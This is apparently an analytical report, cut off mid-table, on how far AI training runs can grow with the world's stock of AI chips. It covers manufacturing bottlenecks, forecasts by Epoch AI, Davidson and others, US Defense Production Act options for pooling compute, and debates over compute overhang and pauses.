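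Before a large run, developers train a series of smaller models to find good settings and predict the result. Kaplan describes loss as useful for this because developers can use it to forecast a model's strength after pretraining. A single series in which each trial is a tenth the size of the next adds only 11% to the total computing. In practice, developers test many settings at each size and must finish one stage before planning the next. A developer that jumped from 1e26 to 1e28 FLOP would be relying on predictions from runs a hundred times smaller, and could waste months of computing on millions of chips if those predictions failed.

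Larger runs also need more data. Nesov guesses that recent Claude models used about 60 tokens of text per active parameter. At that ratio, the formula of 6 × parameters × tokens gives these sizes:

| Run | Active parameters | Training text |
|---|---|---|
| 1e26 FLOP | 530 billion | 32 trillion tokens |
| 1e28 FLOP | 5.3 trillion | 320 trillion tokens |

A run a hundred times larger therefore needs ten times as much text. Good text is scarce at this scale, so the developer would have to repeat some of it or generate more with models. The trained model would also need about ten times as much arithmetic for each token it produced. Demand for tokens is already growing faster than the world's capacity to serve them, so the model would have to be much more useful than its predecessor to justify its running costs.

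A training run of 1e28 FLOP at 30% utilisation takes 9.3 billion H100e-hours, which would cost about $25 billion at the October 2026 price of $2.74 an hour. That is about half of the $50 billion that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified the company would spend on computing in 2026. Renting the world's 33 million H100e for 100 days would cost about $217 billion even if prices did not rise.

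Timing widens the gap further. A model released in late 2026 may have begun training many months earlier, when its developer had far fewer chips. Comparing the run with the current fleet therefore understates how large it was for the developer at the time. Developers also release new models every few months, and a developer that used its whole fleet for a 100-day run would have no capacity left to improve or serve its other products.

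None of these reasons is a physical limit. A developer could make its next run ten times as large by accepting fewer experiments and worse service for a few months. So far, developers have mostly decided on commercial grounds that they would not gain enough from doing so.

### Davidson's estimate of the largest share

Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) models how quickly AI could progress from automating 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks to automating all of them. Progress in the model depends partly on the size of training runs, which Davidson expresses as:

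**largest run = world's FLOP in a year × share used for the run**

He put the realistic maximum for a single run at about 10% of the world's annual FLOP. A run could reach that share by using 30% of the world's chips for four months (0.3 × 4/12 = 0.1). In 2022, he put the largest run three to four orders of magnitude below that maximum, which implies that it used between 0.001% and 0.01% of the world's annual FLOP.

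At 30% utilisation, the world's current 33 million H100e perform about 3.1e29 FLOP in a year, and a tenth of that is 3.1e28. The table compares this maximum with several runs. For 2022, it uses the 280,000 H100e of AI chips in Epoch AI's sales data for that year, and the comparison is with PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters trained on 780 billion tokens.

| Run | Stock | 10% of a year's FLOP | Room to grow |
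|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM, 2.5e24 FLOP | 0.28 million H100e, 2022 | 2.7e26 | about 100-fold |
| Grok 4, 5e26 FLOP | 16 million, end of 2025 | 1.5e28 | 30-fold |
| Grok 4, 5e26 FLOP | 33 million, September 2026 | 3.1e28 | 60-fold |
| A Claude model at 1e26 FLOP | 33 million, September 2026 | 3.1e28 | 310-fold |
| Nesov's guess for 2027, 1.5e27 FLOP | 33 million, September 2026 | 3.1e28 | 20-fold |

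The room today is therefore between 10-fold and about 300-fold, depending on the run. Counting only AI chips, the room in 2022 was about 100-fold, or somewhat higher, since Epoch AI's series leaves out chips sold before that year. On this count, the largest known runs have grown only moderately faster than the stock. Davidson's original figure suggests a steep fall in the room since 2022, but he may have included other kinds of processor.

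Thirty percent of today's chips would be about 10 million H100e, which is more than Google's whole fleet and about twice the combined total of the five largest sites. Reaching Davidson's maximum would take a government or at least two of the biggest owners working together.

In a 2024 study of how far training could grow by 2030, Epoch AI assumed that one company could gather 10 to 40% of the chip supply. The same share of the September 2026 stock would be 3.3 to 13 million H100e, enough for 8.6e27 to 3.4e28 FLOP in 100 days at 30% utilisation. The bottom of the range is realistic, since OpenAI already used about 11% of the world's operational chips at the end of 2025. Google owned about a quarter of the chips sold by then but had rented many of them out. No company has come near 40%, and one with that share would still have to put three-quarters of its chips into a single run for four months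 to match Davidson's example.

### The run that would have needed every accelerator

An earlier calculation, in Lohn and Musser's *AI and Compute* (2022), started from the demand for computing. In 2018, OpenAI researchers had found that the computing used by the largest AI models had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown more than elevenfold per year. Lohn and Musser calculated that if the trend continued, by December 2025 a single model would need every accelerator in every data centre for three years.

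Their estimate of supply used the following inputs:

| Input | Value | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs of all kinds shipped in the second quarter of 2021 | 123 million | 492 million a year |
| Nvidia's share | 15.23% | 75 million a year |
| Share going to data centres | 37% | 28 million a year |
| Nvidia's share of data centre accelerators | 80% | 35 million accelerators a year |
| Working life | 3 years | 105 million in use |
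| Speed achieved by each | 163 teraFLOP/s | 1.7e22 FLOP/s in total |

Over three years, these accelerators would perform about 1.6e30 FLOP. The demand trend implied a model of just over a million petaFLOPS-days at the end of 2021, or about 8.6e25 FLOP (one petaFLOPS-day is 8.64e19 FLOP). Fourteen more doublings over the next four years bring the trend to about 1.5e30 FLOP in December 2025, close to the accelerators' three-year total.

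Lohn and Musser presented this as a reason to expect the trend to break, and suspected it already had. OpenAI's GPT-3 took about 3,600 petaFLOPS-days in 2020, compared with the 20,000 implied by the trend. Cost was another limit, since by 2026 a model on the trend would cost more than the annual output of the United States. They expected the break within two to three years at the latest.

The predicted break in the trend occurred. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 after a training run that Epoch AI estimates at 5e26 FLOP. Had it continued, the earlier trend would have reached a run nearly a thousand times as large by then. Growth had slowed, but Grok 4 still took about 1,600 times as much computing as GPT-3 had five years earlier, an increase of 4.4-fold per year. This fits Epoch AI's finding that the computing used to train frontier language models grows four to five times per year.

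Lohn and Musser's supply estimate was also close, although they assumed far too many chips. They assumed that data centres received 28 million Nvidia GPUs a year, but according to Epoch AI, only about 770,000 A100s, A800s and H100s were sold in 2022. Their figure included chips too weak for large training runs, and they warned that it was probably a substantial overestimate. But later accelerators were far faster than the A100s they used to estimate speed. By the end of 2025, the equivalent of 16 million H100s was in operation, which could deliver about 4.8e21 FLOP/s at 30% utilisation, a little over a quarter of the speed they had assumed.

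An error of that size hardly affects the date. With demand doubling every 3.4 months, it would have reached the smaller supply about six months earlier, and Lohn and Musser calculated that even a tenfold error would move the date by only a year. By the same arithmetic, even a very large reserve of chips lasts only a few years if the largest runs grow much faster than the stock.

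## How long the headroom lasts and when more chips must be made

A developer's share of the world's chips rises as long as its computing power grows faster than the stock. If both grow at steady rates, its share after *t* years is:

**share = starting share × (developer's yearly growth factor / world's yearly growth factor)^t**

Epoch AI illustrated this in May 2026 with OpenAI and Anthropic. If the two together start with 20% of the world's chips and quadruple their computing power every year while the world's stock triples, their share grows by a third each year. It reaches 41% after 2.5 years (0.20 × (4/3)^2.5) and 84% after five, which Epoch AI rounds to 40% and 80%.

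The same formula gives the time needed to reach a given share:

**years = ln(target share / starting share) / ln(developer's factor / world's factor)**

| Developers' growth per year | World's growth per year | From 20% to 40% | From 20% to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 3-fold | 2.4 years | 4.8 years |
| 3.5-fold | 3-fold | 4.5 years | 9.0 years |
| 4-fold | 2.6-fold | 1.6 years | 3.2 years |
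| 4.4-fold | 2.6-fold | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 3.4-fold | 2.6-fold | 2.6 years | 5.2 years |

The starting share matters less than the growth rates. Epoch AI estimated that the two had a 15 to 20% share at the end of 2025, and starting from 15% adds only one year to the times in the first row. If chips take three months to install, the five leading developers together started from about 38% and would reach 80% in 2.6 years at the first row's growth rates.

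No developer can follow this curve all the way to 100%. Unless other users give up chips, all of its growth has to come from newly made ones. In a year, the world adds (its factor − 1) times its stock, and the developer adds (its factor − 1) times its fleet, so:

**share of new chips = current share × (developer's factor − 1) / (world's factor − 1)**

The next table applies this to two developers that quadruple their computing power each year from a 20% share at the end of 2025.

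| Year | Share of new chips if the stock triples | Share of new chips if the stock grows 2.6-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 30% | 38% |
| 2027 | 40% | 58% |
| 2028 | 53% | 89% |
| 2029 | 71% | over 100% |
| 2030 | 95% | – |

Once the two need more than all the new chips, they can keep quadrupling only by taking over installed ones, many of which other customers have reserved for years. Otherwise they can grow only as fast as the total stock of chips. Epoch AI does not expect AI progress to stop at that point, because even constant spending would keep adding chips for years, and developers can train new models with a fixed amount of computing power.

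### What later news says about the projection

Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the stock had grown 2.6-fold a year, more slowly than the illustration assumed. Meanwhile, You found that Anthropic's spending on computing grows fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If each dollar buys 30% more computing power every year, as it has in the past, the two companies' combined fleet grows about 4.4-fold a year. But chip rents rose in 2026, and if a dollar buys no more than it did a year earlier, the fleet grows about 3.4-fold. The last two rows of the first table use these figures. They show the two companies reaching 80% between mid-2028 and early 2031, a range that includes the original projection.

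Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, expects the faster outcome. In August 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, that about a third of the computing power coming online that year was for Anthropic and OpenAI. That share falls between the table's 30% and 38% for 2026. According to 华尔街见闻's *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司*, a Chinese summary of Dylan Patel's forecast, he expects the world to add 30 gigawatts in 2026, 50 in 2027 and 70 in 2028, with the two companies taking half of the new capacity by the end of 2027.

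On Patel's figures, OpenAI and Anthropic would have about 70 gigawatts by the end of 2028, but their published plans are much smaller. Anthropic plans to grow from 5 gigawatts in 2026 to 9.5 in 2027 and over 15 in 2028, according to Parekh (2026) in *Anthropic’s Mega Data Center Sprint ahead of its Mega-AI IPO*. OpenAI forecast "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027 and plans 30 gigawatts by 2030, according to 龙 in *IPO前的军备竞赛！Anthropic11个月内锁定5170亿美元算力，但仍落后OpenAI*. If OpenAI grows steadily between 2027 and 2030, the two companies will have a little over 30 gigawatts at the end of 2028. Either they still have to sign contracts for as much capacity again, or Patel's figures include equipment that the companies' figures leave out.

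Data center capacity under signed contracts can also arrive late. *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* (Uko, 2026) reports that both companies were looking for sites of only 20 to 30 megawatts in September 2026 because their gigawatt projects were late. Construction delays can therefore limit a developer's share even when factories have chips to sell.

### How long a single run can keep growing

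A training run uses only part of a developer's fleet, so its headroom lasts longer than the developer's. The previous section put the room between the largest runs and Davidson's realistic maximum at roughly 20- to 60-fold. With the largest runs growing 4.5-fold a year and the stock 2.6-fold, the time until a run reaches that maximum is:

- 20-fold room: ln(20) / ln(4.5/2.6) = 5.5 years
- 60-fold room: ln(60) / ln(4.5/2.6) = 7.5 years

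If developers began growing their runs tenfold every year, the same headroom would last only two to three years. OpenAI and Anthropic combined may not have enough chips before 2027 for a run at Davidson's maximum, and each would have to commit nearly all of its chips to it.

### Three ways to get more chips from factories

A developer that has run out of chips to rent can try to get a larger share of the chips that factories already make. This takes weeks if the manufacturer has spare capacity and more than a year if it does not. Patel told the Dwarkesh Podcast in March 2026 that Google had raised its TPU orders several times within six weeks in the third quarter of 2025, largely to supply Anthropic. When Google asked for still more, TSMC was sold out and could offer perhaps 5 to 10% extra for 2026. Nvidia had ordered earlier, on terms that did not let it cancel. SemiAnalysis expects Nvidia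 to have about 70% of TSMC's 3-nanometre capacity by 2027.

A chip designer can also change what it makes with the capacity it has. When export rules stalled sales of the H200 to China in March 2026, Nvidia switched that capacity to its newer Rubin chips, according to CNAS. Changes like these determine who gets chips and which models, but they do not increase the supply of wafers.

Factories can make more AI chips by switching capacity from phones, computers and other products. Some of this happens quickly. TSMC's 3-nanometre lines went from about 70% busy in early 2025 to full by the end of that year, and Apple, once their main customer, is moving to the 2-nanometre process. Patel thinks that little capacity is left to take from phones and computers. TSMC's accounts also suggest that the reserve is limited. Smartphones brought in 21% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and high-performance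 computing, which includes AI chips, brought in 68%. Moving all of the phone business across would give high-performance computing a one-time increase of 31%. AI chip sales grow that much in three and a half months at a growth rate of 2.5-fold a year. TSMC is unlikely to make this move, since CNAS reports that it reserves capacity for long-standing customers such as Apple even at lower prices.

New factories increase chip output the most but take the longest, with construction alone lasting two to four years according to CNAS. 张 reports in *台积电Q3净利润7631亿元新台币超预期，同比激增68.7%，毛利率小幅承压* that TSMC had nearly 20 plants under construction in October 2026, compared with the four or five it normally builds at once. According to a transcript of TSMC's October earnings call, published by 张 in *台积电法说会*, the second Arizona fab should start volume production of 3-nanometre chips in the third quarter of 2027,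 slightly earlier than planned, and TSMC will build another 3-nanometre fab in Tainan for production in the first half of 2028. The Tainan fab would start production less than two years after its announcement, which is fast, though TSMC may have begun preparing earlier.

### What limits chip production

An AI chip needs logic wafers for its processor, high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and advanced packaging to join the two. Logic and memory factories both use lithography machines to print the finest circuit patterns.

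| Input | Supply in 2026 | Planned growth | Time to expand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced wafers | 3-nanometre lines full | several 3-nanometre fabs in 2027–2028; 2-nanometre capacity to more than double in 2027 | 2–4 years per fab |
| Packaging | tight but easing | new plants in Taiwan | shorter than for a fab |
| High-bandwidth memory | well short of demand | makers increased investment in 2026 | several years per fab |
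| Lithography machines | about 70 of the most advanced type a year | ASML's total capacity up 30% in 2027 and perhaps 30% more in 2028 | several years |

**Wafers.** Patel estimates that one gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips takes about 55,000 wafers at 3 nanometres, 6,000 at 5 nanometres and 170,000 for memory. TSMC has been running some machines above their planned capacity and delaying maintenance to make more wafers. Customers have booked its 2-nanometre capacity through 2028, and a planned fourth fab in Arizona was fully booked before construction began. In April 2026, TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, said supply would not meet demand until 2027. By October he could no longer say whether the gap would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their orders while TSMC expanded (郑, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*).

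Packaging was the main limit on AI chip production in 2023, but the limit eased because packaging is a much simpler process than making the chips. Shortages still affect individual buyers. CNAS reports that a shortage of TSMC's packaging capacity led analysts to cut their forecast of Google's 2026 output from four million chips to three million.

**Memory.** A gigabyte of HBM takes three to four times as many wafers as a gigabyte of ordinary memory, so expanding HBM production takes a large amount of memory away from phones and computers. AI already accounts for most of the demand for DRAM, the type of memory used to make HBM, and each new AI chip carries more HBM than the last. The three large manufacturers, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, cut investment in 2023 and 2024 while they were losing money. Memory density has also barely improved in a decade, so they need new factories to make much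 more. The head of SK Hynix said the shortage could last until 2030.

**Lithography.** The most advanced machines print with extreme ultraviolet light (EUV). Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and each costs $300 million to $400 million. Patel calculates how many of them a gigawatt of Rubin chips needs:

- 55,000 wafers × 20 EUV passes per wafer = 1.1 million passes for the 3-nanometre chips
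- with the 5-nanometre chips and memory, about 2 million passes
- 75 wafers an hour × 8,760 hours × 90% availability = about 590,000 passes a year per machine
- 2 million / 590,000 = 3.4 machines, which Patel rounds to 3.5

He estimates that 250 to 300 EUV machines are already in factories and expects about 700 by 2030. Those 700 could supply 200 gigawatts a year if they made only AI chips. His forecast of 70 gigawatts for 2028 would take about 245 machines, roughly half of those likely to be in use by then. He expects EUV machines to become the tightest limit in 2028 or 2029.

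ASML has since planned a faster expansion than Patel assumed. It intended to raise capacity by 30% in 2027 and possibly by another 30% in 2028 (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*). ASML said this would still fall short of demand in both years and was considering a larger expansion (Nordqvist, 2026, *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*). If EUV output grew at those rates, ASML would make about 118 machines in 2028, while Patel had expected little more than 100 a year by 2030. But the total number of EUV machines in factories by 2030 would be only about 790 instead of 700, enough for roughly 225 gigawatts a year. A late increase in orders changes the total slowly because most of the machines that will be working in 2030 are already installed or due within the next few years.

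### Can money speed up production?

Some people expect high prices to solve the shortage. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* argues that chip factories are cheap compared with what buyers pay for AI hardware. TSMC had invested $150 billion over five years, and Nvidia's 2025 earnings could have covered all of TSMC's investment for the previous three years. Patel's lithography figures support this argument, since a gigawatt of capacity costs about $50 billion and depends on $1.2 billion of EUV machines. Buyers could pay suppliers far more for faster expansion without raising the total cost much.

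Manufacturers still have good reasons to hesitate to expand. According to CNAS, chipmakers expanded after the COVID-19 shortages, then found that customers had ordered twice to secure supplies. Repeated gluts have reduced the number of large memory makers from more than 20 in the 1990s to three. Wei has said he is "very nervous" about whether AI demand is real. A factory takes many years to earn back its cost, and a developer's revenue may not last that long.

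Investment has nevertheless risen sharply. TSMC will spend $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026, and analysts expect $75 billion to $90 billion in 2027. This supports the optimists on the size of the response but not its speed, because the new fabs will add little before late 2027. Customers have already reserved much of the new fabs' output. For 2026 and most of 2027, higher prices will mainly determine who gets the chips.

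Epoch AI expected spending on AI data centres and chips to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world economic output, and noted that it takes up most of the operating profits of the hyperscalers leading the expansion. For the stock to keep growing fourfold a year, spending would have to roughly triple each year, because each dollar buys only about 30% more computing power than the year before. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would exceed $9 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI says spending would have to more than double each year, and considers this feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically. Patel expects a little over $2 trillion in 2028, well below the roughly $3 trillion that tripling would require that year.

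Borrowing may not be the first obstacle. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's expansion, including $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of TPUs. The chip company Broadcom agreed to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of that if Anthropic stops paying. Most of this supported debt pays 5.75% interest. Investors lent the other $4.5 billion without such support, at 8.5%. The same lenders plan to finance more than 20 gigawatts through 2028. But their confidence could fade. CoreWeave's shares and bonds fell sharply in October 2026 amid worries about returns on AI spending.

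### AI 2027's forecast and the outcome so far

In *Compute Forecast*, published with *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, Dean (2025) expected the total computing power of the world's AI chips to grow about 2.25-fold a year. He attributed a factor of 1.35 to chip designs with more computing power per unit of silicon and a factor of 1.65 to factories making more chips.

The table compares his totals, in millions of H100e, with Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 and an extrapolation that assumes sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year. The last column assumes a one-quarter delay between sale and operation.

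| End of year | Dean's forecast | Sold | Running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 18 | 20 | 16 |
| 2026 | 40 | about 53 | about 42 |
| 2027 | 100 | about 135 | about 107 |

The forecast has held up well, especially when read as a count of running chips. Dean also expected the leading developer to have 15 to 20% of the world's computing power by the end of 2027, up from about 5% at the end of 2024. OpenAI had about 11% of the running chips at the end of 2025, slightly ahead of that path.

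He was less accurate about what would limit production. He estimated that AI chips had used at most 3% of TSMC's 5- and 3-nanometre output in 2023, and thought wafers were very unlikely to be a constraint before 2028. TSMC's 3-nanometre lines were full about two years earlier. He did expect packaging and memory to limit production. The packaging shortage eased, while memory became as scarce as he feared. He also expected $600 billion of data centre spending in 2026, but the actual figure is over $1 trillion. Part of that pays for sites that will open later, but buyers have also had to pay more per chip than he assumed.

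### Old chips and better ones

Owners eventually switch chips off, which reduces the stock. If sales grow steadily and every chip runs for the same number of years, the share of all chips ever sold that is still running is:

**share still running = 1 − 1 / (yearly growth factor)^(years of life)**

| Yearly growth | Three-year life | Five-year life |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6-fold | 94% | 99% |
| 1.7-fold | 80% | 93% |
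| 1.3-fold | 54% | 73% |

Chip retirement hardly matters at the current growth rate, but it would matter much more if production slowed. If sales were constant and chips lasted three years, the stock would stop growing after three years.

*Thoughts on the AI buildout* assumes that chips lose all their value after three years, when newer designs make them obsolete. Patel disagrees in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute* (2026), arguing that an old chip becomes more valuable when better models can earn more from it and new chips are scarce. The many renewals of H100 contracts in 2026 support him. Meta has extended the planned life of some older data centres because it cannot buy new servers fast enough. An owner short of electricity rather than chips has a reason to replace old chips, since GB200s give about 1.7 times as much computing power as H100s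 from the same electricity.

Better designs also let factories supply more computing power without making more wafers. At Dean's rate of 1.35-fold a year, the same number of wafers would supply about 80% more computing power after two years. But newer chips need more memory, which may be the scarcer input.

Dean expected wafer limits to slow the growth in chip production to about 1.25-fold a year after 2027. With better designs adding 1.35-fold a year, computing power would grow about 1.7-fold a year. He made that estimate before TSMC began building so many fabs at once, so it may be too low. If it is right, a run that already uses the largest possible share of the stock would take over four years to grow another tenfold, compared with about a year and a half at the largest runs' recent growth rate of 4.5-fold a year.

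## What pooled compute means for governments

A government could order rival cloud companies to put their chips into one training run, which no company can do. It could also limit how many chips factories make or export, or set rules for large runs. The chips already installed affect how well each of these measures would work.

### An American national project

In November 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence. In a study for Epoch AI, *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) estimated how large a training run such a project could carry out. They assumed that the government would bring most private AI chips in the United States under one organisation, and that yearly spending would match the peak share of national output spent on the Manhattan Project or the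 Apollo programme. They found that the project could then complete a run of 2e29 FLOP by the end of 2027, about two years ahead of the normal trend. That is 500 times their estimate for Grok 3, the largest run known at the time.

One of their two calculations starts from Apollo's peak budget, which would be $244 billion a year today. They assume that 80% of the money buys hardware for three years, that an H100 supplies 2.2e10 FLOP/s per dollar at 16 bits, and that this figure improves by 30% a year:

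- 0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2e10 FLOP/s per dollar = 1.7e22 FLOP/s, or 17 million H100e
- 1.7e22 FLOP/s × 8.64e6 seconds × 40% utilisation × 2 for 8-bit arithmetic = 1.2e29 FLOP

The other calculation adds the chips that American companies already had to those they would probably buy anyway by the end of 2027, for a total of 27 million H100e. Berg and Ho write that these could perform about 3e29 FLOP in 100 days. Their assumptions of 40% utilisation and 8-bit arithmetic give 1.9e29 FLOP, which agrees with their headline figure. With 16-bit arithmetic and the 30% utilisation used for the ceilings above, the result is 7e28 FLOP.

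Berg and Ho's power estimate of 7.4 gigawatts looks much too low. In ordinary servers with cooling, 27 million H100s would draw about 38 gigawatts. Better chips alone would reduce this to 7.4 only if the average chip were five times as efficient as an H100. Berg and Ho seem to assume that chips at 40% utilisation draw only 40% of their rated power, but a chip waiting for data still draws much of its power. At the power per H100-equivalent of Colossus 2, the largest site today, 27 million H100-equivalents would need about 23 gigawatts before cooling. Berg and Ho proposed to supply a single site from the 8.8 gigawatts of gas plants due in 2027, which would not be enough. Installed chips already have power, so pooling them across many sites would largely avoid this problem.

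Pooling existing chips accounts for only a small part of the 500-fold increase. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling alone would give the project four to five times as much computing power as the largest private one, or about a year of normal growth. The remaining factor of 100 to 125 comes from chips that had not yet been made in 2025 and from giving one run a much larger share of the total. Later data support the four-to-five-fold estimate. If OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's operational computing power at the end of 2025, as Epoch AI estimates, and the United States had 72%, all American chips together had about five to seven times the computing power of OpenAI's fleet.

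The stock of AI chips has grown faster than the study expected. If the United States has kept its 72% share, about 24 million H100e were running there in September 2026, and that number will pass 27 million around the end of the year. Those 24 million could perform about 6e28 FLOP in 100 days at 16 bits and 30% utilisation. Private spending is about $1 trillion worldwide in 2026, four times what an Apollo-sized programme would cost. A national project would now gain more compute by redirecting chips that companies have already bought than by buying its own.

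Berg and Ho do not recommend or predict such a project. They note that a war over Taiwan, which might prompt it, could also cut off the supply of chips. Heavy government buying would raise prices. Developers would also need time for trial runs before scaling up a run a thousandfold. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer and more work than expected, even though the increase in scale was much smaller.

### What the Defense Production Act allows

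A president who wanted to gather chips by compulsion would probably use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law. Title III of the act provides money for production and purchases, and the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator (2024) argued that a president could use the act to acquire GPUs for a public cloud. Congress caps the balance that the act's fund can carry over from year to year at $750 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). At the October 2026 price of $2.74 an hour, $750 million would rent about 114,000 H100e for 100 days, and a larger pool would need a new appropriation.

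In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, which refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The act's powers of compulsion are in Title I. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, Rozenshtein (2026) explains that Title I lets the president move government orders ahead of all others, which agencies do regularly, including for software and IT services. It also lets him force companies to accept contracts, and lets him allocate "materials, services, and facilities" as he sees fit. The government rationed metals this way during the Korean War but has barely used the allocation power since.

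Applied to AI chips, these powers would have roughly the following legal footing:

| Government demand | Power | Legal footing |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia fills a government order for chips first | priority | well established |
| A cloud company serves a government computing order first | priority | well established, though not at this scale |
| A cloud company removes its customers from a whole site and joins it to others | allocation | broad wording, largely untested |
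| Meta hands over chips that it does not normally rent out | compelled contract or allocation | disputed |
| A developer trains a new model to the government's design | compelled contract | disputed, with possible free-speech objections |

Lawyers disagree mainly about whether the government can demand something a company does not already sell. Rozenshtein reports that the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency think it can. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, replies that Congress would have had to grant that power clearly. The Commerce Department's rules partly support Baker, because by default a company may reject an order for a service it does not perform. Courts have also grown sceptical of agencies that claim vast powers under vague laws.

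This dispute matters less for an order to rent out chips than for an order to train a model, since cloud companies already rent out chips. It matters more if the government also demands new network equipment, or chips that an owner keeps for its own use. A company that objected would probably comply under protest, because refusal is a crime, and ask a court to suspend the order. CSET's *A DPA for the 21st Century* suggests reserving the allocation power for emergencies.

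The Defense Production Act does not let the president seize data centres or power plants. Berg and Ho assume that the government could use it to requisition electricity generation, but Congress let the power to requisition property expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. In April 2026, President Trump used Title III of the act to support grid and energy projects, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Title III provides loans and grants for new capacity and does not take electricity from existing users.

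Congress has to renew most of the Defense Production Act regularly. An amendment printed in the Congressional Record (2026) moved its expiry from 30 September to 11 December 2026. The amendment was part of a spending bill that became law in September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. The act was still in force in late October, when Trump invoked it to raise oil production, as Jeyaretnam (2026) reports in *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production*. The act has lapsed twice in the past 40 years, most recently in October and November 2025, so it could lapse again during a 100-day run.

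In April 2026 a House committee voted 41 to 0 to approve a bill that would renew the act for five years but narrow Title I. Under the bill, the president could use Title I's priority powers only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. At present he needs only to find that the national defence requires a scarce material and that the government cannot get it without serious disruption to the civilian market. The bill had no Senate counterpart by mid-August.

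### Compensation and existing contracts

The government would still have to pay for a priority order, and the Commerce Department's rules forbid suppliers from charging more for it than for a comparable private order. The government would therefore pay close to market rent. Renting all 24 million H100e in the United States for 100 days would cost about $158 billion at $2.74 an hour per H100e. Owners would need that money to repay their loans, since customers would presumably stop paying once they lost access to the chips.

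The customers would be in a worse position. The act protects a supplier from damages when it breaks a contract to obey an order, and the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* lists the section containing this protection among the few that do not expire. Customers would also find it hard to claim compensation from the government. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), a company had a valuable contract to buy steel, but the government took over the steelmaker's production. The Supreme Court held that the government had frustrated the contract without taking it, and owed the buyer nothing. A developer that leases specific machines might argue that it has lost property as well as a contract, but nobody has tested this argument for AI chips.

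A developer would probably lose more than the rent, judging by Anthropic's revenue per dollar of computing, and its customers would also suffer losses. A government could reduce the damage by taking research chips first and leaving those that serve users, but the pool would then be much smaller.

Owners could also cooperate through voluntary agreements, which the act provides for under government supervision. It gives participants a defence against antitrust claims, which rival cloud companies would need if they joined their sites. The section of the act on these agreements does not expire either.

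### Whether to use the headroom early

Some researchers worry about the gap between today's runs and the largest possible one because a developer could close it suddenly. In his *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson supposes that AI can already do a fifth of the economy's cognitive tasks, and that training with 100 times as much computing would enable it to do all of them. If developers could then quickly increase the computing used for training 100-fold, AI could go from doing a fifth of these tasks to all of them in a single step. In Davidson's example, one large buyer takes most of Nvidia's or TSMC's output for a year. Pooling installed chips could be faster still, since Anthropic took over Colossus 1 in about two months.

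Society would have little time to react to such a jump. Davidson points out that slower progress gives people longer to notice warning signs and to do safety research on less capable systems that resemble the dangerous ones. If developers used up the headroom now, while AI systems are weaker, it could not produce a sudden jump later.

The argument depends on how much extra computing separates the two levels of ability. Davidson's best guess is a factor of 10,000, but he would not be surprised by 10 or by 100 million. The largest runs could grow about 20- to 60-fold before reaching his realistic maximum. That would close the gap if the factor is 10, but cover less than half of it, counted in tenfold steps, if it is 10,000. He also guesses that, because of the engineering involved, developers would need about two years for each tenfold increase in a run's share of the world's chips, though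 he can imagine a hundredfold increase in one year.

Davidson does not conclude that developers should scale up now, because larger runs today might alert investors and governments to what AI can do and so bring advanced AI forward by many years. Safety researchers would then have less time before the dangerous period but more time during it. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* finds that this depends on when investment peaks. Spending more early does not change the maximum speed if investment peaks before AI begins to speed up its own development, but it makes the acceleration significantly faster if investment is still rising at that point. Spending is still growing steeply in 2026, so the second case seems closer to reality, which weakens the argument for using the headroom early.

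The same worry applies to pauses. If a rule capped the largest run at 1e27 FLOP for two years while the stock of chips kept growing 2.6-fold a year, the gap between that cap and Davidson's maximum would grow from about 30-fold to 210-fold. Research on training methods would probably continue, so the first run after the pause could be a larger advance than its size suggests. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* looked for comparable jumps in other technologies and found none. This is only mild evidence against the worry, because few technologies have had a large stock of general-purpose machines ready for a new use.

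Others doubt a jump is possible because developers would run into different limits. Epoch AI notes that clusters of over 100,000 chips typically take one to two years to build and gigawatt sites up to three. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributes a slowdown in the growth of pretraining runs to a shortage of chips and to the discovery of cheaper ways to improve models. Construction times are a weak objection to pooling, which uses existing sites, but the need for trial runs, suitable networks and much more training data is a stronger one. Given these constraints, a tenfold jump within a year is plausible, but a hundredfold jump is unlikely unless a government accepts a high risk of failure.

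### Limits on making or exporting chips

A government that wants to slow AI can restrict the supply of chips, because a few companies make nearly all of them. Fewer chips are then added, but those already installed stay in place.

Makers had sold about 42 million H100e of AI chips by the end of September 2026. The table shows what share would still be running if all production had stopped then and every chip lasted exactly three or five years.

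| Years after the stop | Three-year life | Five-year life |
|---|---|---|
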